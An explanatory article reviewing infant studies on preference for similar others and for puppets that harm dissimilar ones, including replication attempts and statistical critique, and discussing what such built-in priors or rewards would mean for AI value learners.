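# Infants' preference for similar others and what it implies for building human-like values into AI

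## How infants' social preferences are measured, and what a built-in prior is

Developmental psychologists have reported for about two decades that infants favour people and puppets who share their taste in food, their language or their accent. In some experiments, infants also choose a puppet that mistreats a character with different tastes. These experiments are part of wider research on whether humans are born with leanings about whom to like and which acts are good.

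The findings also bear on artificial intelligence. Some researchers who want AI systems to care about people propose giving those systems something like human social drives, or human starting assumptions about what is good. If people start life with evaluative leanings, whether an AI that learns values should start with the same ones depends largely on what they are. If infants favour both kindness and people like themselves, a faithful copy would favour both too. The answer also depends on how well researchers can tell what a baby favours, since a six-month-old cannot answer questions and they must infer its preferences from what it reaches for and looks at.

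### The helper and the hinderer

Much of this research builds on an experiment reported in *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom, 2007). Six- and ten-month-olds watched a wooden "climber" with googly eyes try to get up a hill and slide back twice. On the third try, either a helper pushed the climber to the top from below, or a hinderer pushed it to the bottom from above. The infants watched the two endings in alternation until their attention fell to a set level. An experimenter then held out the helper and the hinderer. All 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper. If infants reached at random, all 12 six-month-olds would choose the helper about once in 4,000 runs of the experiment.

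In these shows, the target is the character that others act toward. A character that mistreats the target is called the harmer, or the hinderer if it blocks the target's goal.

Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom then replaced the climber with a block that had no eyes and never moved by itself. Infants chose the character that pushed the block up as often as the one that pushed it down, so a preference for upward motion cannot explain the original result. The researchers also paired each character with a neutral one that had done nothing to the climber. Infants preferred the helper to the neutral character, and the neutral character to the hinderer. The original choice between helper and hinderer could not show whether infants liked the helper, disliked the hinderer, or both.

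The three psychologists took the infants' young age as support for the view that social evaluation is a biological adaptation. In *Moral Judgment and Action in Preverbal Infants and Toddlers*, Hamlin (2013) built on this view to propose an innate moral core, which would help explain why every known culture has some notion of right and wrong. This idea has held up better than the experiment. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) report in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* that when 37 laboratories jointly repeated the helper and hinderer test, the results did not support the predicted preference.

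### The puppet-choice task

In a puppet-choice task, the experimenter records which of two puppets the infant first touches while looking at it. *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (Hamlin, 2015) describes the procedure. The infant sits at the edge of a parent's lap, and the parent closes their eyes. An experimenter who does not know which character did what brings in a board with the two puppets about 30 centimetres apart, asks "Who do you like?" and lowers the board into reach. Each infant makes one choice, and the researchers compare the group's total with the even split expected by chance.

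Interpreting that reach as a preference for the helper assumes that nothing else caused it. Some babies reach to the same side every time. Researchers therefore vary the helper's side and colour from infant to infant, which stops such habits from producing a false preference but still leaves them in the data as noise. Parents may also steer the baby without meaning to. Cruz-Khalili, Bettencourt and colleagues (2019), in *Use of Repeated Within-Subject Measures to Assess Infants' Preference for Similar Others*, point out that nobody asked the parents in the 2007 study to close their eyes. That is a fair criticism of the original results, but parental influence cannot explain all the findings, because in Hamlin's 2015 experiment parents did close their eyes during the choice and 20 of 24 infants still chose the helper.

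It is harder to establish that the infants respond to the help at all. Scarf, Imuta and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, noticed that the climber in the original show bounced up and down at the top of the hill after the helper's push. They made new videos in which the bounce came at different moments, and ten-month-olds reached for whichever character had appeared with the bouncing, even if it was the hinderer. Hamlin replied that the climber in those videos had loose pupils that often pointed downhill, so infants may never have grasped that it wanted to go up. Hamlin then showed 24 infants the original footage and another 24 the Scarf footage, each with a bounce after the help. In the first group 20 infants chose the helper, compared with only 9 in the second. So the bounce alone is not enough to make infants reach for a character. But the result also means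 that an apparently moral preference can depend on which way a puppet's eyes point.

Even a solid result from one reach per infant can't show how consistent each infant's preference is. Suppose 75% of infants choose the helper. Three quarters of them might choose it every time and the rest never, or every infant might have a weak preference and choose it three times in four. McMillan and colleagues make the general point that a task can detect an effect in a group and still reveal little about whether the same infant would respond the same way again.

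### Looking as liking, looking as surprise

Three-month-olds cannot yet reach for a puppet, so researchers study where they look instead. In preferential looking, two people or things appear side by side and a coder records how long the infant looks at each. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, used this method over video calls. Twenty-four infants saw a bear drop its ball. One rabbit, the helper, always rolled the ball back, and another, the hinderer, always ran off with it. Both rabbits then appeared on screen for 30 seconds. The infants looked at the helper for 10.1 seconds on average and at the hinderer for 6.6, and 22 of the 24 looked longer at the helper.

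Those times show that the infants told the rabbits apart and looked longer at one of them. Concluding that they liked that rabbit requires a further assumption, since people also stare at things that worry them. In *Should infant psychology rely on the violation-of-expectation method?*, Paulus (2022), a sharp critic of much looking-time research, still regards preferential looking as the least controversial of these methods, because inferring a visual preference goes little beyond what the coder timed. A null result is harder to interpret, because an infant who looks equally at both rabbits may see no difference, or may see one and not care about it.

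In a violation-of-expectation test, researchers treat longer looking as a sign that the infant did not expect what happened. *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024) traces the method to a 1985 experiment on physical objects. Infants of five and a half months watched a screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees like a drawbridge. The experimenters then put a box in its path. In one event, the screen stopped at 120 degrees, where the hidden box would block it. In the other, it swung through the full 180 degrees, as if the box were not there. Infants looked longer at the full swing, but not when the box was out of the way.

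So the same behaviour can support different conclusions depending on the test. Suppose an infant looks longer at a character who attacks a friend. Researchers using a preferential-looking test would conclude that the infant likes the attacker, while those using a violation-of-expectation test would conclude that the infant did not expect the attack. McMillan and colleagues say that longer looking could also reflect interest or confusion, and that current tasks rarely let researchers tell these explanations apart.

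Good controls narrow the possible explanations for why infants look longer at one event than another. In one experiment that Margoni and colleagues describe, a tall toy rabbit passed behind a screen with a window in it but did not appear in the window. Infants looked longer at this than at a short rabbit, which could pass below the window unseen. The difference disappeared for other infants who had first seen two tall rabbits, one on either side of the screen, and so could work out that there were two rabbits and neither had crossed the window. The idea that infants just find tall rabbits more interesting does not predict this result.

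Scenes with people or puppets are harder to interpret. Paulus cites a study of whether 15-month-olds understand false beliefs, in which boxes moved by themselves and a toy slice of watermelon slid from one box to another. The experimenters had to assume that infants attended to what the actress could see and not to the moving toy. Paulus would abandon the method, while Stahl and Kibbe (2022) defend it as an important tool for infant research. Their defence seems strong for experiments with a screen and a box. Experiments on social groups are more like the watermelon study, so Paulus's objection has to be answered for each one.

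People can expect something, even with good reason, without approving of it, as adults do when they expect rain but don't want it. HealthDay's *Babies Identify and Prefer Helpful People* reported at the time that the 2007 team used both a reaching test and a violation-of-expectation test, which gave different results. Ten-month-olds looked longer when the climber later approached the hinderer, as though they expected it to go to the helper. Six-month-olds showed no such difference, although every infant of that age had reached for the helper.

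### Similarity, familiarity, groups and hostility

Even a clean measurement would not show what about the other person matters to the infant. Discussions of "infant bias" conflate several things that can occur separately.

A similarity preference means favouring someone because they share one's own taste or trait. In the usual test, as Cruz-Khalili and colleagues describe it, an infant picks between two foods, two puppets declare opposite tastes, and the infant picks a puppet. An infant who likes crackers could choose the puppet that also likes them without thinking of cracker-eaters as a kind of people.

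Infants' preference for what is familiar comes from exposure, and a familiar person need not resemble the infant. A native accent is both familiar and shared, so studies of language can't easily separate a preference for familiar people from a preference for similar ones.

Understanding group membership requires more of an infant than preferring similar others. An in-group is the set of people an individual treats as belonging with them, and an out-group is the set they treat as not belonging. The marker that identifies a group can be arbitrary. Psychologists call a group minimal when its members share only something like a made-up name. Evidence that infants think in groups would have to show them drawing conclusions from the marker itself, such as expecting two individuals with the same made-up name to help each other.

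Hostility differs from all of these because it puts a negative weight on another's welfare. A welfare weight is a number for how much another's gain or loss counts to an agent. Someone who gives friends a weight of 1 and strangers a weight of 0.5 will help a friend first but will still help a stranger when the sacrifice is small. Someone who gives strangers a weight of −0.5 counts a stranger's loss as a gain and will sacrifice something to cause it. Both are parochial, since both give more weight to similar or familiar others, but the negative weight is much more dangerous to strangers. An infant with either pattern could reach for the similar puppet over the dissimilar one. To detect a negative weight, an experimenter has to let the infant choose between a character that helps the dissimilar target and one that harms it, and preferably compare each with a neutral character, as Hamlin, Wynn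 and Bloom did. Hamlin reports that infants prefer puppets who hinder those unlike the infants, and suggests that infants may treat the harmer as the enemy of an enemy.

### Early and innate

A trait is innate if it arises from inherited structure and not from particular experience. Under Hamlin's similar test, a moral core should emerge even in an infant who has had no specific experience of help or harm, has not seen others helped or harmed, and has not been taught about right and wrong.

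A preference that appears early in life isn't necessarily built in. In a study by Bushnell that Paulus recounts, babies a few hours old preferred to look at their mother's face over a stranger's only if they had already spent enough time looking at her. If babies can learn a face in a few hours, they can learn a good deal about help from six months of being fed, lifted and comforted. Margoni and colleagues, who defend rich interpretations of infant looking, concede that we usually can't tell much about how infants acquired an expectation from the age at which they have it.

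Some arguments for innateness are stronger than a trait's early appearance. Hamlin notes that five-month-olds preferred a puppet that harmed a puppet that had hindered another over one that helped it, and that most of these infants were first-borns who had presumably never seen a punishment. They are therefore unlikely to have learned the preference directly from examples, though they could still have learned something more general, such as a link between bad characters and bad outcomes. Hamlin also points out that late appearance does not prove that a trait is learned; beards, for example, appear late but are inherited.

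### Value learners, priors and reward functions

Proposals to copy human starting points into AI use "starting point" in two senses, and the example of a kitchen robot can illustrate the difference. The robot cooks for a family and has to find out what they like. This makes it a value learner, an AI system that works out its goals from evidence about what people want or approve of.

A prior is what a learner assumes before it sees evidence. Suppose the robot starts with odds of 4 to 1 that the family dislikes bitter food, and that empty plates after a bitter meal are three times as likely if the family likes bitter food as if it doesn't. The robot serves chicory and the plates come back empty, so by Bayes' rule the odds drop to 4 to 3. A second round of empty plates takes them to 4 to 9, and the robot's estimate is now that the family probably likes bitter food. Enough evidence can correct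 any wrong prior except complete certainty, because a zero in the odds stays zero however many times it is multiplied.

A reward function is the rule that scores a learner's experiences and so shapes what it comes to want. Suppose the robot earns a point for each plate that a family member empties. It will learn to get the family to empty more plates. If they begin to overeat, it will still earn points, and a doctor's warning won't change its score. Neither will a guest's untouched dinner, so the robot may know exactly what the guest would have enjoyed and still have no reason to cook it. Evidence can revise a prior, whereas a reward function determines what counts as good evidence or a good outcome.

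A built-in prior is an assumption that evolution or an engineer puts in place before the learner has any experience. An infant's preference for similar others might be one. The infant might in effect assume that those who share its tastes will treat it well, and meeting a few kind strangers with different tastes would weaken that assumption. Or the preference might work as a reward, so that similar company feels better however well strangers behave. Experimenters can't distinguish these possibilities from one reach in one session. They would have to supply contrary evidence and see whether the preference faded.

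The physicist and AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes has a theory of the brain that supports treating social instincts in general as rewards. According to an essay in Asterisk, the theory holds that a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, learns a model of the world from experience, while a mostly fixed steering subsystem in the hypothalamus and brainstem issues the rewards that train it. The details are far from validated, according to the essay. But if Byrnes is right, and if partiality toward one's own kind is an inherited instinct, then meeting pleasant strangers would improve an infant's beliefs about strangers without necessarily changing how rewarding it finds their company.

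## Puppet-choice experiments on shared tastes and harm to others

Karen Wynn, one of the three psychologists behind the helper and hinderer test, later reported with her laboratory at Yale that infants care who shares their tastes in snacks and mittens. Wynn, Kiley Hamlin and two colleagues then tested how infants respond to a puppet that steals from someone whose tastes differ from the infant's. Their results are the main evidence that infant partiality can include hostility.

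### Crackers or green beans

Mahajan and Wynn (2012), in *Origins of "Us" versus "Them"*, asked whether babies prefer similar others before they have language or much exposure to their culture's norms. Each infant chose between graham crackers and green beans, and two puppets then tried both foods. Cruz-Khalili and colleagues, who later restaged the show, report that the puppeteer lowered a puppet's face into a bowl, made eating noises, and raised it toward the infant with a high-pitched "yum" for one food or a low-pitched "yuck" for the other. The other puppet had the opposite tastes. The infant then chose between the two puppets.

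Of 32 infants, 27 (84%) chose the puppet that liked the food they had picked. If infants reached at random, 27 or more would choose that puppet in about one of every 18,000 runs of the experiment. Another 16 infants saw the puppets and chose one before picking a food, and only 7 of them (44%) had chosen the puppet whose taste turned out to match their own.

The infants who picked a food last presumably had tastes of their own during the show. If so, sharing a taste with a puppet affected infants' choice of puppet only after they had acted on that taste. Mahajan and Wynn called the food-first order the high-salience version, reasoning that picking a food makes the match easier to notice. The infants who picked a food last did not copy their chosen puppet's taste either, since copying would have pushed the number of matches above half.

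The order also changed what the parents knew. A parent who had just watched the baby pick crackers could guess which puppet the baby was expected to prefer, but not if the food choice came last. Cruz-Khalili and colleagues suggest that parents or experimenters may have unintentionally influenced the infants' reach. They found no sign of such influence in their own experiments, but those experiments did not reproduce the food result, so they are weak evidence about what caused it.

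A single grab at a bowl is also a rough measure of taste. Cruz-Khalili and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 infants of about 16 months chose four times between red and purple Cheerios. About 29% picked the same colour every time, and another 29% picked each colour twice. Random picking would give about 13% and 38%, so some of the infants had a steady preference and many did not. Crackers and beans differ far more than two colours of cereal, so a single pick between them probably reflects a real taste more often. But if an infant grabbed a bowl at random, the "similar" puppet matched that choice without sharing a real preference.

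### Shared taste and mere resemblance

Wynn's laboratory also varied what the infants chose between. Wynn (2021), in *Değer Çatışmasının Kökenleri*, the Turkish translation of a 2016 essay, reports the same preference when infants and puppets chose between yellow and orange mittens, and when they chose between graham crackers and Cheerios. The Cheerios version is a useful check because babies typically like crackers better than green beans, so a puppet that prefers beans might strike a cracker-eater as odd as well as different. Babies tend to like crackers and Cheerios equally, so neither taste is odd.

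The preference disappeared when an experimenter assigned the mittens instead of letting the infant and puppets choose. If the infant and one puppet were given orange mittens and the other puppet a yellow one, the infant did not favour the puppet with the matching mitten. Adults, by contrast, favour members of even a minimal group. Mahajan and Wynn infer that infants sort others into "like me" and "not like me", and that a trivial similarity is enough for this but a wholly arbitrary one is not. Wynn goes further and concludes that people care about shared values from the earliest ages that researchers can test.

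"Values" is too strong a word for a preference between mittens, and a simpler explanation might cover the same results. An infant who has just picked crackers may pay more attention to them. It would then notice mainly that one puppet made a pleasant sound over the crackers and the other a disgusted one, and reach for the pleasant puppet without comparing either puppet with itself. That would also explain why the order of events matters. The mitten experiment does not rule this out, because when puppets are given mittens rather than choosing them, neither they nor the infant can show a taste.

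According to Wynn, three-year-olds' preferences fall between those of infants and adults. They prefer people who share their opinions or hair colour and, more weakly, people wearing the same colour shirt. Wynn thinks this suggests that a preference for like-minded people may be inborn, while culture may teach children to care about arbitrary similarities as well. If so, only part of adult group bias would be inherited.

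Wynn also suggests how the preference might be useful. Someone who shares your taste for bass may know where to catch them. A shared taste, such as a fondness for fried spiders, can also reveal that someone grew up in the same culture, and people who agree can act together against rivals. The fishing example gives an infant a reason to stay near similar people but not to wish others harm. Only the benefits that depend on rival groups would favour hostility, so it is worth testing separately whether infants are hostile to dissimilar others as well as drawn to similar ones.

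### The rabbit that loses its ball

In *Not Like Me = Bad* (2013), Hamlin, Mahajan and colleagues ran that test in four phases with 9- and 14-month-old infants. Each infant again picked crackers or beans. Two rabbit puppets then tasted both foods, and one showed the same taste as the infant while the other showed the opposite.

In the third phase, one of those rabbits was the target in new shows. The rabbit bounced and caught a ball several times, then dropped it, and the ball bounced toward one of two dog puppets at the back of the stage. The helper dog returned the ball in some shows, and the harmer dog ran away with it in the others. The infant then chose between the two dogs in the usual way, and the experimenter who held them out did not know which rabbit the infant had seen.

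The dogs never expressed a taste in food, so any effect of shared taste on the infants' choice between them had to come through the rabbit. When the rabbit shared the infant's taste, 75% of the 9-month-olds (12 of 16) and all eight 14-month-olds reached for the dog that helped it. When the rabbit did not share the infant's taste, 81% of the 9-month-olds (13 of 16) and all eight 14-month-olds reached for the dog that harmed it. Infants who liked beans behaved the same way as infants who liked crackers.

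The bouncing-climber objection from *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* does not apply to this reversal, because the dogs made the same movements whichever rabbit had dropped the ball. Babies who were drawn to a movement would have chosen the same dog in both conditions. Steering by parents is also a weaker explanation than usual, since a parent who nudged a baby toward the "right" dog would presumably choose the kind one.

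The groups of 14-month-olds were very small, however. A unanimous choice in a group of eight is unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't show that nearly all infants that age would choose the same way. If only 70% of infants that age would, all eight would still do so about once in 17 tries.

### Why the neutral puppet matters

Hamlin, Mahajan and colleagues ran a second experiment to find out whether infants liked the dissimilar rabbit's harmer, disliked its helper, or both. As in the 2007 study, they added a neutral puppet, which jumped up and down alone on the stage. Each infant then chose between the neutral puppet and either the helper or the harmer. The team tested 64 infants of each age, 16 for each combination of rabbit and choice.

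The table shows how many infants favoured kindness to the similar rabbit or harm to the dissimilar one. The rows with a neutral puppet combine the two choices.

| Target | Choice | 9-month-olds | 14-month-olds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar rabbit | Helper over harmer | 12 of 16 | 8 of 8 |
| Similar rabbit | Helper over neutral, or neutral over harmer | 21 of 32 | 23 of 32 |
| Dissimilar rabbit | Harmer over helper | 13 of 16 | 8 of 8 |
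| Dissimilar rabbit | Harmer over neutral, or neutral over helper | 16 of 32 | 28 of 32 |

Among the 14-month-olds who had seen the dissimilar rabbit, 15 of 16 chose the harmer over the neutral puppet, and 13 of 16 chose the neutral puppet over the helper, so they seem to have both liked the harmer and disliked the helper.

The 15 of 16 result is the hardest to reconcile with a benign reading. An infant that didn't care about the dissimilar rabbit would give its welfare a weight of zero and have no reason to prefer the harmer to the neutral puppet. An infant that cared a little would prefer the helper. A negative weight predicts the order these infants showed, with the harmer first, the neutral puppet next and the helper last.

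The evidence was weaker for the similar rabbit. Twelve of 16 fourteen-month-olds chose the helper over the neutral puppet, and 11 of 16 chose the neutral puppet over the harmer. Neither result alone is clearly different from chance, but the two combined are.

In these experiments, the only evidence that infants favour harm to dissimilar others before their first birthday comes from the first experiment, where 13 of 16 nine-month-olds preferred the harmer of the dissimilar rabbit to its helper. Infants with that preference should also prefer the harmer to a neutral puppet, or a neutral puppet to the helper, or both. Yet when the neutral puppet was one of the options, infants of this age split exactly evenly. Hamlin, Mahajan and colleagues think that the younger infants judge in the same way as the older ones but less robustly, and the extra puppet may have been too much for them to keep track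 of. It is also possible that the first result exaggerated a weak preference or arose by chance.

The older infants also seem to have had trouble with the neutral puppet. The team excluded 28 fourteen-month-olds from the second experiment, nearly a third of those who took part, compared with nine of the younger infants. Ten of the 28 would not choose a puppet and another ten were fussy. The researchers suspect that the comparison was difficult and the session too long. The fourteen-month-olds who remained in the sample were therefore a more selected group than is apparent from the table.

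The reported sample sizes don't quite match either. The abstract gives more than 200 infants, but the final samples in the text add up to 180. Including the 43 excluded infants would bring the total to 223, which may explain the larger figure. For the first experiment, the text gives 36 nine-month-olds, but the two groups in the results chart add up to 32. The reported percentages fit groups of 16, so this mismatch probably doesn't affect the result.

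### Punishment, pleasure or alliance

Hamlin, Mahajan and colleagues offer several explanations for the preference and don't choose among them. Infants may see the theft of the dissimilar rabbit's ball as deserved punishment. Adults and children expect worse behaviour from people who differ from them in trivial ways, and infants may do the same. Or infants may simply enjoy the misfortune of someone they dislike (schadenfreude).

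The remaining explanation is that infants treat the enemy of their enemy as a friend. An infant may take the theft as a sign that the dog shares its dislike of the rabbit. The researchers remark that it would be surprising if infants cared about shared taste in food but not in friends.

These explanations have different implications for how infants value others. If infants feel schadenfreude, they place a negative weight on the rabbit's welfare, because its loss is itself what attracts them. If they believe the rabbit deserves punishment, they also count its loss as good, but only as long as they expect it to behave badly, and a few kind acts by the rabbit might change that. If they are looking for allies, they could be indifferent to the rabbit's loss and still prefer the harmer to the neutral puppet, because only the harmer has shown that it shares their dislike of the rabbit.

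Including the neutral puppet therefore narrows the possible explanations but doesn't settle whether infants want the rabbit to suffer. A better test would be an accident in which the ball rolls off the stage by itself. An infant that enjoys the rabbit's misfortune should be as pleased as it was by the theft, while an infant looking for allies would learn nothing about potential allies. The alliance explanation also assumes that infants treat help and harm as signs of how characters feel about each other. Other researchers have tested this assumption by measuring infants' looking times.

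Hamlin, Mahajan and colleagues caution that infants could have responded this way by evaluating one rabbit at a time, without forming categories such as "green-bean lovers" or "individuals like me", placing the rabbits in them, or judging the dogs by the group they had helped or harmed. The experiments are therefore evidence of a similarity preference that affects judgments of third parties, but not of an in-group and an out-group.

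The researchers nonetheless suspect a link with group bias, which they think may rest partly on an "inborn or early-developing" tendency to like similar people and dislike different ones. An early-developing tendency could be learned. Hamlin told UBC News, in *Friend or foe* (2013), that the findings do not mean xenophobia or conflict between groups is inevitable, and that they show why it is important to raise children in ways that confront such biases directly.

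### Harm to a wrongdoer

Three of the four researchers had already found that infants will favour a thief when the victim has done something wrong. *How infants and toddlers react to antisocial others* (Hamlin, Wynn and colleagues, 2011) compared infants of five and eight months. The infants watched a duck try to get a rattle out of a box, according to National Geographic's *Infants prefer a nasty moose if it punishes an unhelpful elephant*. One elephant helped the duck lift the lid, and another jumped on the lid and slammed it shut. One of the elephants then dropped a ball it was playing with. One moose gave the ball back and another stole it, and the infant chose between the two moose.

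Live Science's *Even Babies Think Crime Deserves Punishment* reports that there were 32 infants of each age. Lumen Learning's online psychology course *Adolescent Development* reports that at eight months, 75% preferred the giver when the elephant had been helpful, and 81% preferred the thief when the elephant had slammed the lid. By coincidence, the 9-month-olds tested two years later produced the same percentages for rabbits with similar and dissimilar tastes.

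The groups are too small for the exact match to mean much, but the resemblance complicates the flattering interpretation of the 2011 result. Commenting on that study for National Geographic, the psychologist Uta Frith said that toddlers seem to have more or less adult moral understanding, because they can tell appropriate reward from appropriate punishment. But adults don't think people deserve to lose their property for liking green beans. If infants respond to a difference in taste much as they respond to cruelty, both results could come from liking whoever mistreats someone they dislike, which involves no idea of justice. Lumen Learning similarly advises students to treat revenge or just deserts as only one hypothesis about what the infants did.

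The 2011 study did rule out a simpler explanation, that infants were matching bad with bad and chose the nasty moose because the show already contained a nasty elephant. The researchers had the duck, the victim of the slammed lid, play with the ball and drop it. Infants preferred the moose that gave the ball back, even though the duck had been part of an equally nasty scene. This makes matching an unlikely explanation for the rabbit experiments too, although they had no such control.

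Five-month-olds in the 2011 study preferred the giver whatever the elephant had done. Hamlin later tested infants averaging four and a half months, showing them the box scenes repeatedly until their interest dropped. With the extra exposure, 25 of 28 chose the giver when the target had helped, and 21 of 27 chose the thief when it had hindered. The infants in 2011 had therefore probably forgotten or failed to take in what the elephant did, rather than starting with a general liking for helpers. The 2013 team did not test shared tastes in infants younger than nine months, and they acknowledge that younger infants may like all helpers in those experiments before becoming selective.

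In a 2011 study, Hamlin, Wynn and colleagues asked 32 children aged 19 to 23 months to give a treat to one of two dog puppets, and most gave it to the helpful one. When asked to take a treat away, the children mostly took it from the antisocial one. Taking a treat is closer to causing harm than choosing a puppet that harmed another, though the children were asked to do it and most took from a puppet that had behaved badly. The food experiments did not test whether infants would take something from the dissimilar rabbit.

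### Limits to early altruism

In *Not Noble Savages after all* (2018), Wynn, Bloom and colleagues accept that toddlers help others but argue that this help is selective from the start. They support this with babies' preference for puppets that share their tastes and for puppets that harm those with different tastes. They reject the popular view that people are born with indiscriminate kindness and learn to discriminate later. They attribute a version of that view to Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello, who found that toddlers will spontaneously help an adult struggling to open a cabinet, and described young children as "rather indiscriminate altruists".

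They overstate the evidence when they cite the 2013 experiments to claim that babies are driven more by a desire to see other-minded individuals treated badly than by a desire to see like-minded ones treated well. The 14-month-olds did show a stronger pattern for the dissimilar rabbit (28 of 32, against 23 of 32 for the similar one), but Hamlin, Mahajan and colleagues found that the difference was not statistically significant. The results are evidence of both hostility and kindness in the older infants, but they don't establish which is stronger.

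The larger argument does not depend on that claim, because Wynn and colleagues also cite studies in which children help real people. In one, two adults each failed to hand a toy to a 21-month-old, one because she was teasing and the other because she dropped it. When both later asked for a toy, the toddlers tended to give it to the adult who had tried. Familiarity also affects how much children help. In many helping studies, the experimenter first plays a friendly game with the child, such as rolling a ball back and forth. When researchers replaced the game with a greeting, helping fell by about half. Wynn and colleagues suspect that children would offer a complete stranger little or no spontaneous help, although that goes beyond what the experiment showed.

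These results count against indiscriminate kindness, but they don't imply a negative weight for strangers. The puppet experiments go further and suggest that harm to some individuals can be attractive, but they measure only whom infants prefer to approach. Wynn and colleagues distinguish how someone treats a single partner from which partner they choose, and most of their evidence on moral bias concerns partner choice.

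A study of older children comes closer to measuring a negative weight. Wynn, Paul Bloom and Mark Sheskin let children divide resources between themselves and another child. Most children under seven chose two for themselves and one for the other child over two each. Many also chose one for themselves and none for the other child over two each, giving something up to leave the other child with less. Suppose a child values a division at its own share plus *w* times the other child's share, where *w* is a welfare weight. Two each is worth 2 + 2*w*, and one for the child alone is worth 1, so the child will choose the latter only if *w* is below −0.5.

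Wynn and colleagues interpret this as a wish to be ahead of others. It did not depend on the other child having different tastes, so spite in early childhood does not depend only on similarity. The infant experiments did not include a comparable test of how much an infant would give up to see a dissimilar character harmed. Such a test may be feasible, since Wynn and a colleague have found that infants will choose a smaller offering from a kind character over a larger one from a mean character, unless the difference is extreme.

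Wynn and colleagues still hold that human morality has an innate basis that includes infants' liking for fairness and for kindness between others. But they attribute much of what people admire in adult morality to later development, when culture and reasoning can lead people to overcome some of their early biases. For instance, older children become more willing to accept equal shares, and many adults come to reject the discrimination by accent that babies show.

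## Attempts to repeat the puppet-choice results

Wynn, Hamlin and their colleagues ran both the food and harm studies, so the results may depend on chance or on some detail of how this group runs its sessions. Other laboratories have since repeated the food study once, on a small scale, and the older helper and hinderer test many times. Most of these attempts did not find the original preference.

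### The food study with 44 infants

Cruz-Khalili and colleagues repeated the crackers and green beans puppet show with infants aged 8 to 15 months. In their first experiment, 20 infants chose a puppet before they chose a food, the order in which Mahajan and Wynn had found no preference. In the second, 24 infants chose a food first, the order in which 27 of Mahajan and Wynn's 32 infants (84%) had picked the similar puppet. The team also varied what parents knew, to test whether parents were influencing the babies' choices.

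| Order of choices | What parents learned before the first puppet choice | Infants choosing the similar puppet | Two-tailed p value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puppet, then food | Nothing extra | 6 of 10 | 0.75 |
| Puppet, then food | That their infant had picked crackers (untrue) | 5 of 10 | 1.00 |
| Food, then puppet | Nothing extra | 6 of 12 | 1.00 |
| Food, then puppet | The purpose of the research | 2 of 12 | 0.04 |

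The third group is the closest repeat of the 84% condition, and it split evenly.

The p values in the table are recalculated from the group counts because several of the published values are wrong. For the last group, Cruz-Khalili and colleagues give 0.016, which is the probability of exactly 2 in 12 if infants reach at random. A two-tailed test must also count all other splits at least as uneven, in either direction, which raises the figure to 0.039. For 6 of 12 they give 0.225, but the correct value is 1 because an even split is the most likely result of random reaching.

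Their overall totals are also unreliable. They report that 39% of the 44 infants chose the similar puppet, but the group counts add up to 19, or 43%. The lower figure seems to come from scoring the second group's choices by the food that parents were told about instead of the food the infant picked. Correcting these errors does not reveal a preference for the similar puppet.

The team fixed its sample sizes in advance, which prevents researchers from stopping data collection when the results look good. *Preference for Similar Others* (Bettencourt, Cruz-Kahlili and colleagues, 2015), a conference poster about the first experiment, listed the planned total of 20 infants when the team had tested only one.

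### How much twelve infants can rule out

A sample of 12 infants is small, but it is enough to test for a large effect. If 84% of infants really preferred the similar puppet, six or fewer in a group of 12 would prefer it only about 0.6% of the time. If the true rate were 65%, this would happen about 21% of the time. The even split is therefore strong evidence against a preference as large as the original one, but weak evidence against a modest one.

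The original 84% was itself an estimate from 32 infants. If the true rate were 70%, Mahajan and Wynn would have had about a 5% chance of finding 27 or more matches, and Cruz-Khalili and colleagues about a 12% chance of finding six or fewer. Chance would then have raised the first result and lowered the second, but neither result would be extraordinary.

The last group makes a modest preference harder to defend. The two groups that chose a food first had 8 matches out of 24, and a result this low would occur about 0.2% of the time if the true rate were 65%. However, most of the added evidence comes from the group with 2 matches out of 12, and nobody had predicted that infants would prefer the dissimilar puppet. Chance seems a likelier explanation for that result than parents discouraging the expected choice after reading about the research. An odd result could have appeared in any of four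 groups. Parents in the other group also read the same page after their infants had made three to five choices, and those infants did not then turn against the similar puppet.

### Side habits

Cruz-Khalili and colleagues asked each infant to choose between the puppets several times, switching the puppets' sides between choices. In the first experiment, 15 of the 20 infants reached to the same side on at least four of their five choices. An infant reaching at random would do this 37.5% of the time, so chance would produce seven or eight such infants on average, and 15 or more in only about one in 1,400 runs of the experiment. By contrast, only three infants picked the similar puppet at least four times, and random reaching would produce about four.

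The puppets' similarity may have encouraged infants to keep reaching to the same place. Both were lambs, one in a yellow shirt and one in orange. Cruz-Khalili and colleagues cite an experiment by Diedrich and colleagues in which infants kept reaching to the same place when two targets were identical, but not when the second target was highly distinctive. An infant who forgot which lamb liked crackers would have no basis for choosing between them except their positions.

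Because researchers vary which side each puppet is on, a habit of reaching to one side can't create a false preference, but it can make a real one look smaller. Suppose half the infants reach out of habit and the other half choose the similar puppet 84% of the time. The habitual reachers will split evenly between the puppets, so the whole group will choose the similar one 67% of the time.

By the same arithmetic, if more than about a third of infants reached to one side out of habit, we would expect fewer than the original 84% to choose the similar puppet, even if all the rest chose it. Either fewer of Mahajan and Wynn's infants had a side habit on their one reach, or their result was lucky.

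Infants may not have a habit of reaching to one side when they make their first choice. In the second experiment, 12 infants made three to five choices before their parents read about the research and five more afterwards. Cruz-Khalili and colleagues saw no clear pattern of side choices in the earlier choices, but in the five later ones, 10 of the 12 infants reached to the same side at least four times. The infants may have got bored or stopped comparing the puppets as the offers went on. Cruz-Khalili and colleagues acknowledge that offering the puppets in rapid succession may have encouraged the habit, and they suggest leaving one to five minutes between choices, perhaps with a new puppet show before each.

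They also argue for repeated choices because an innate or strong preference should be fairly reliable. An earlier study by Nighbor and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the food study, gives some reason to doubt that infants' preference for the helper is that reliable. Thirteen of 20 infants reached for the helper on their first choice. Over five choices, four infants picked the helper at least four times and another four picked the hinderer that often, which is about what random reaching would produce. If the first reach did express a preference, that preference was too weak or too brief to influence the next four.

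### What the parents knew

Parents in the 84% condition had seen which food their baby picked, and some may have read about the research before they came. Cruz-Khalili and colleagues point out that the Yale laboratory had a public website describing its studies, including the idea that babies might prefer puppets like themselves.

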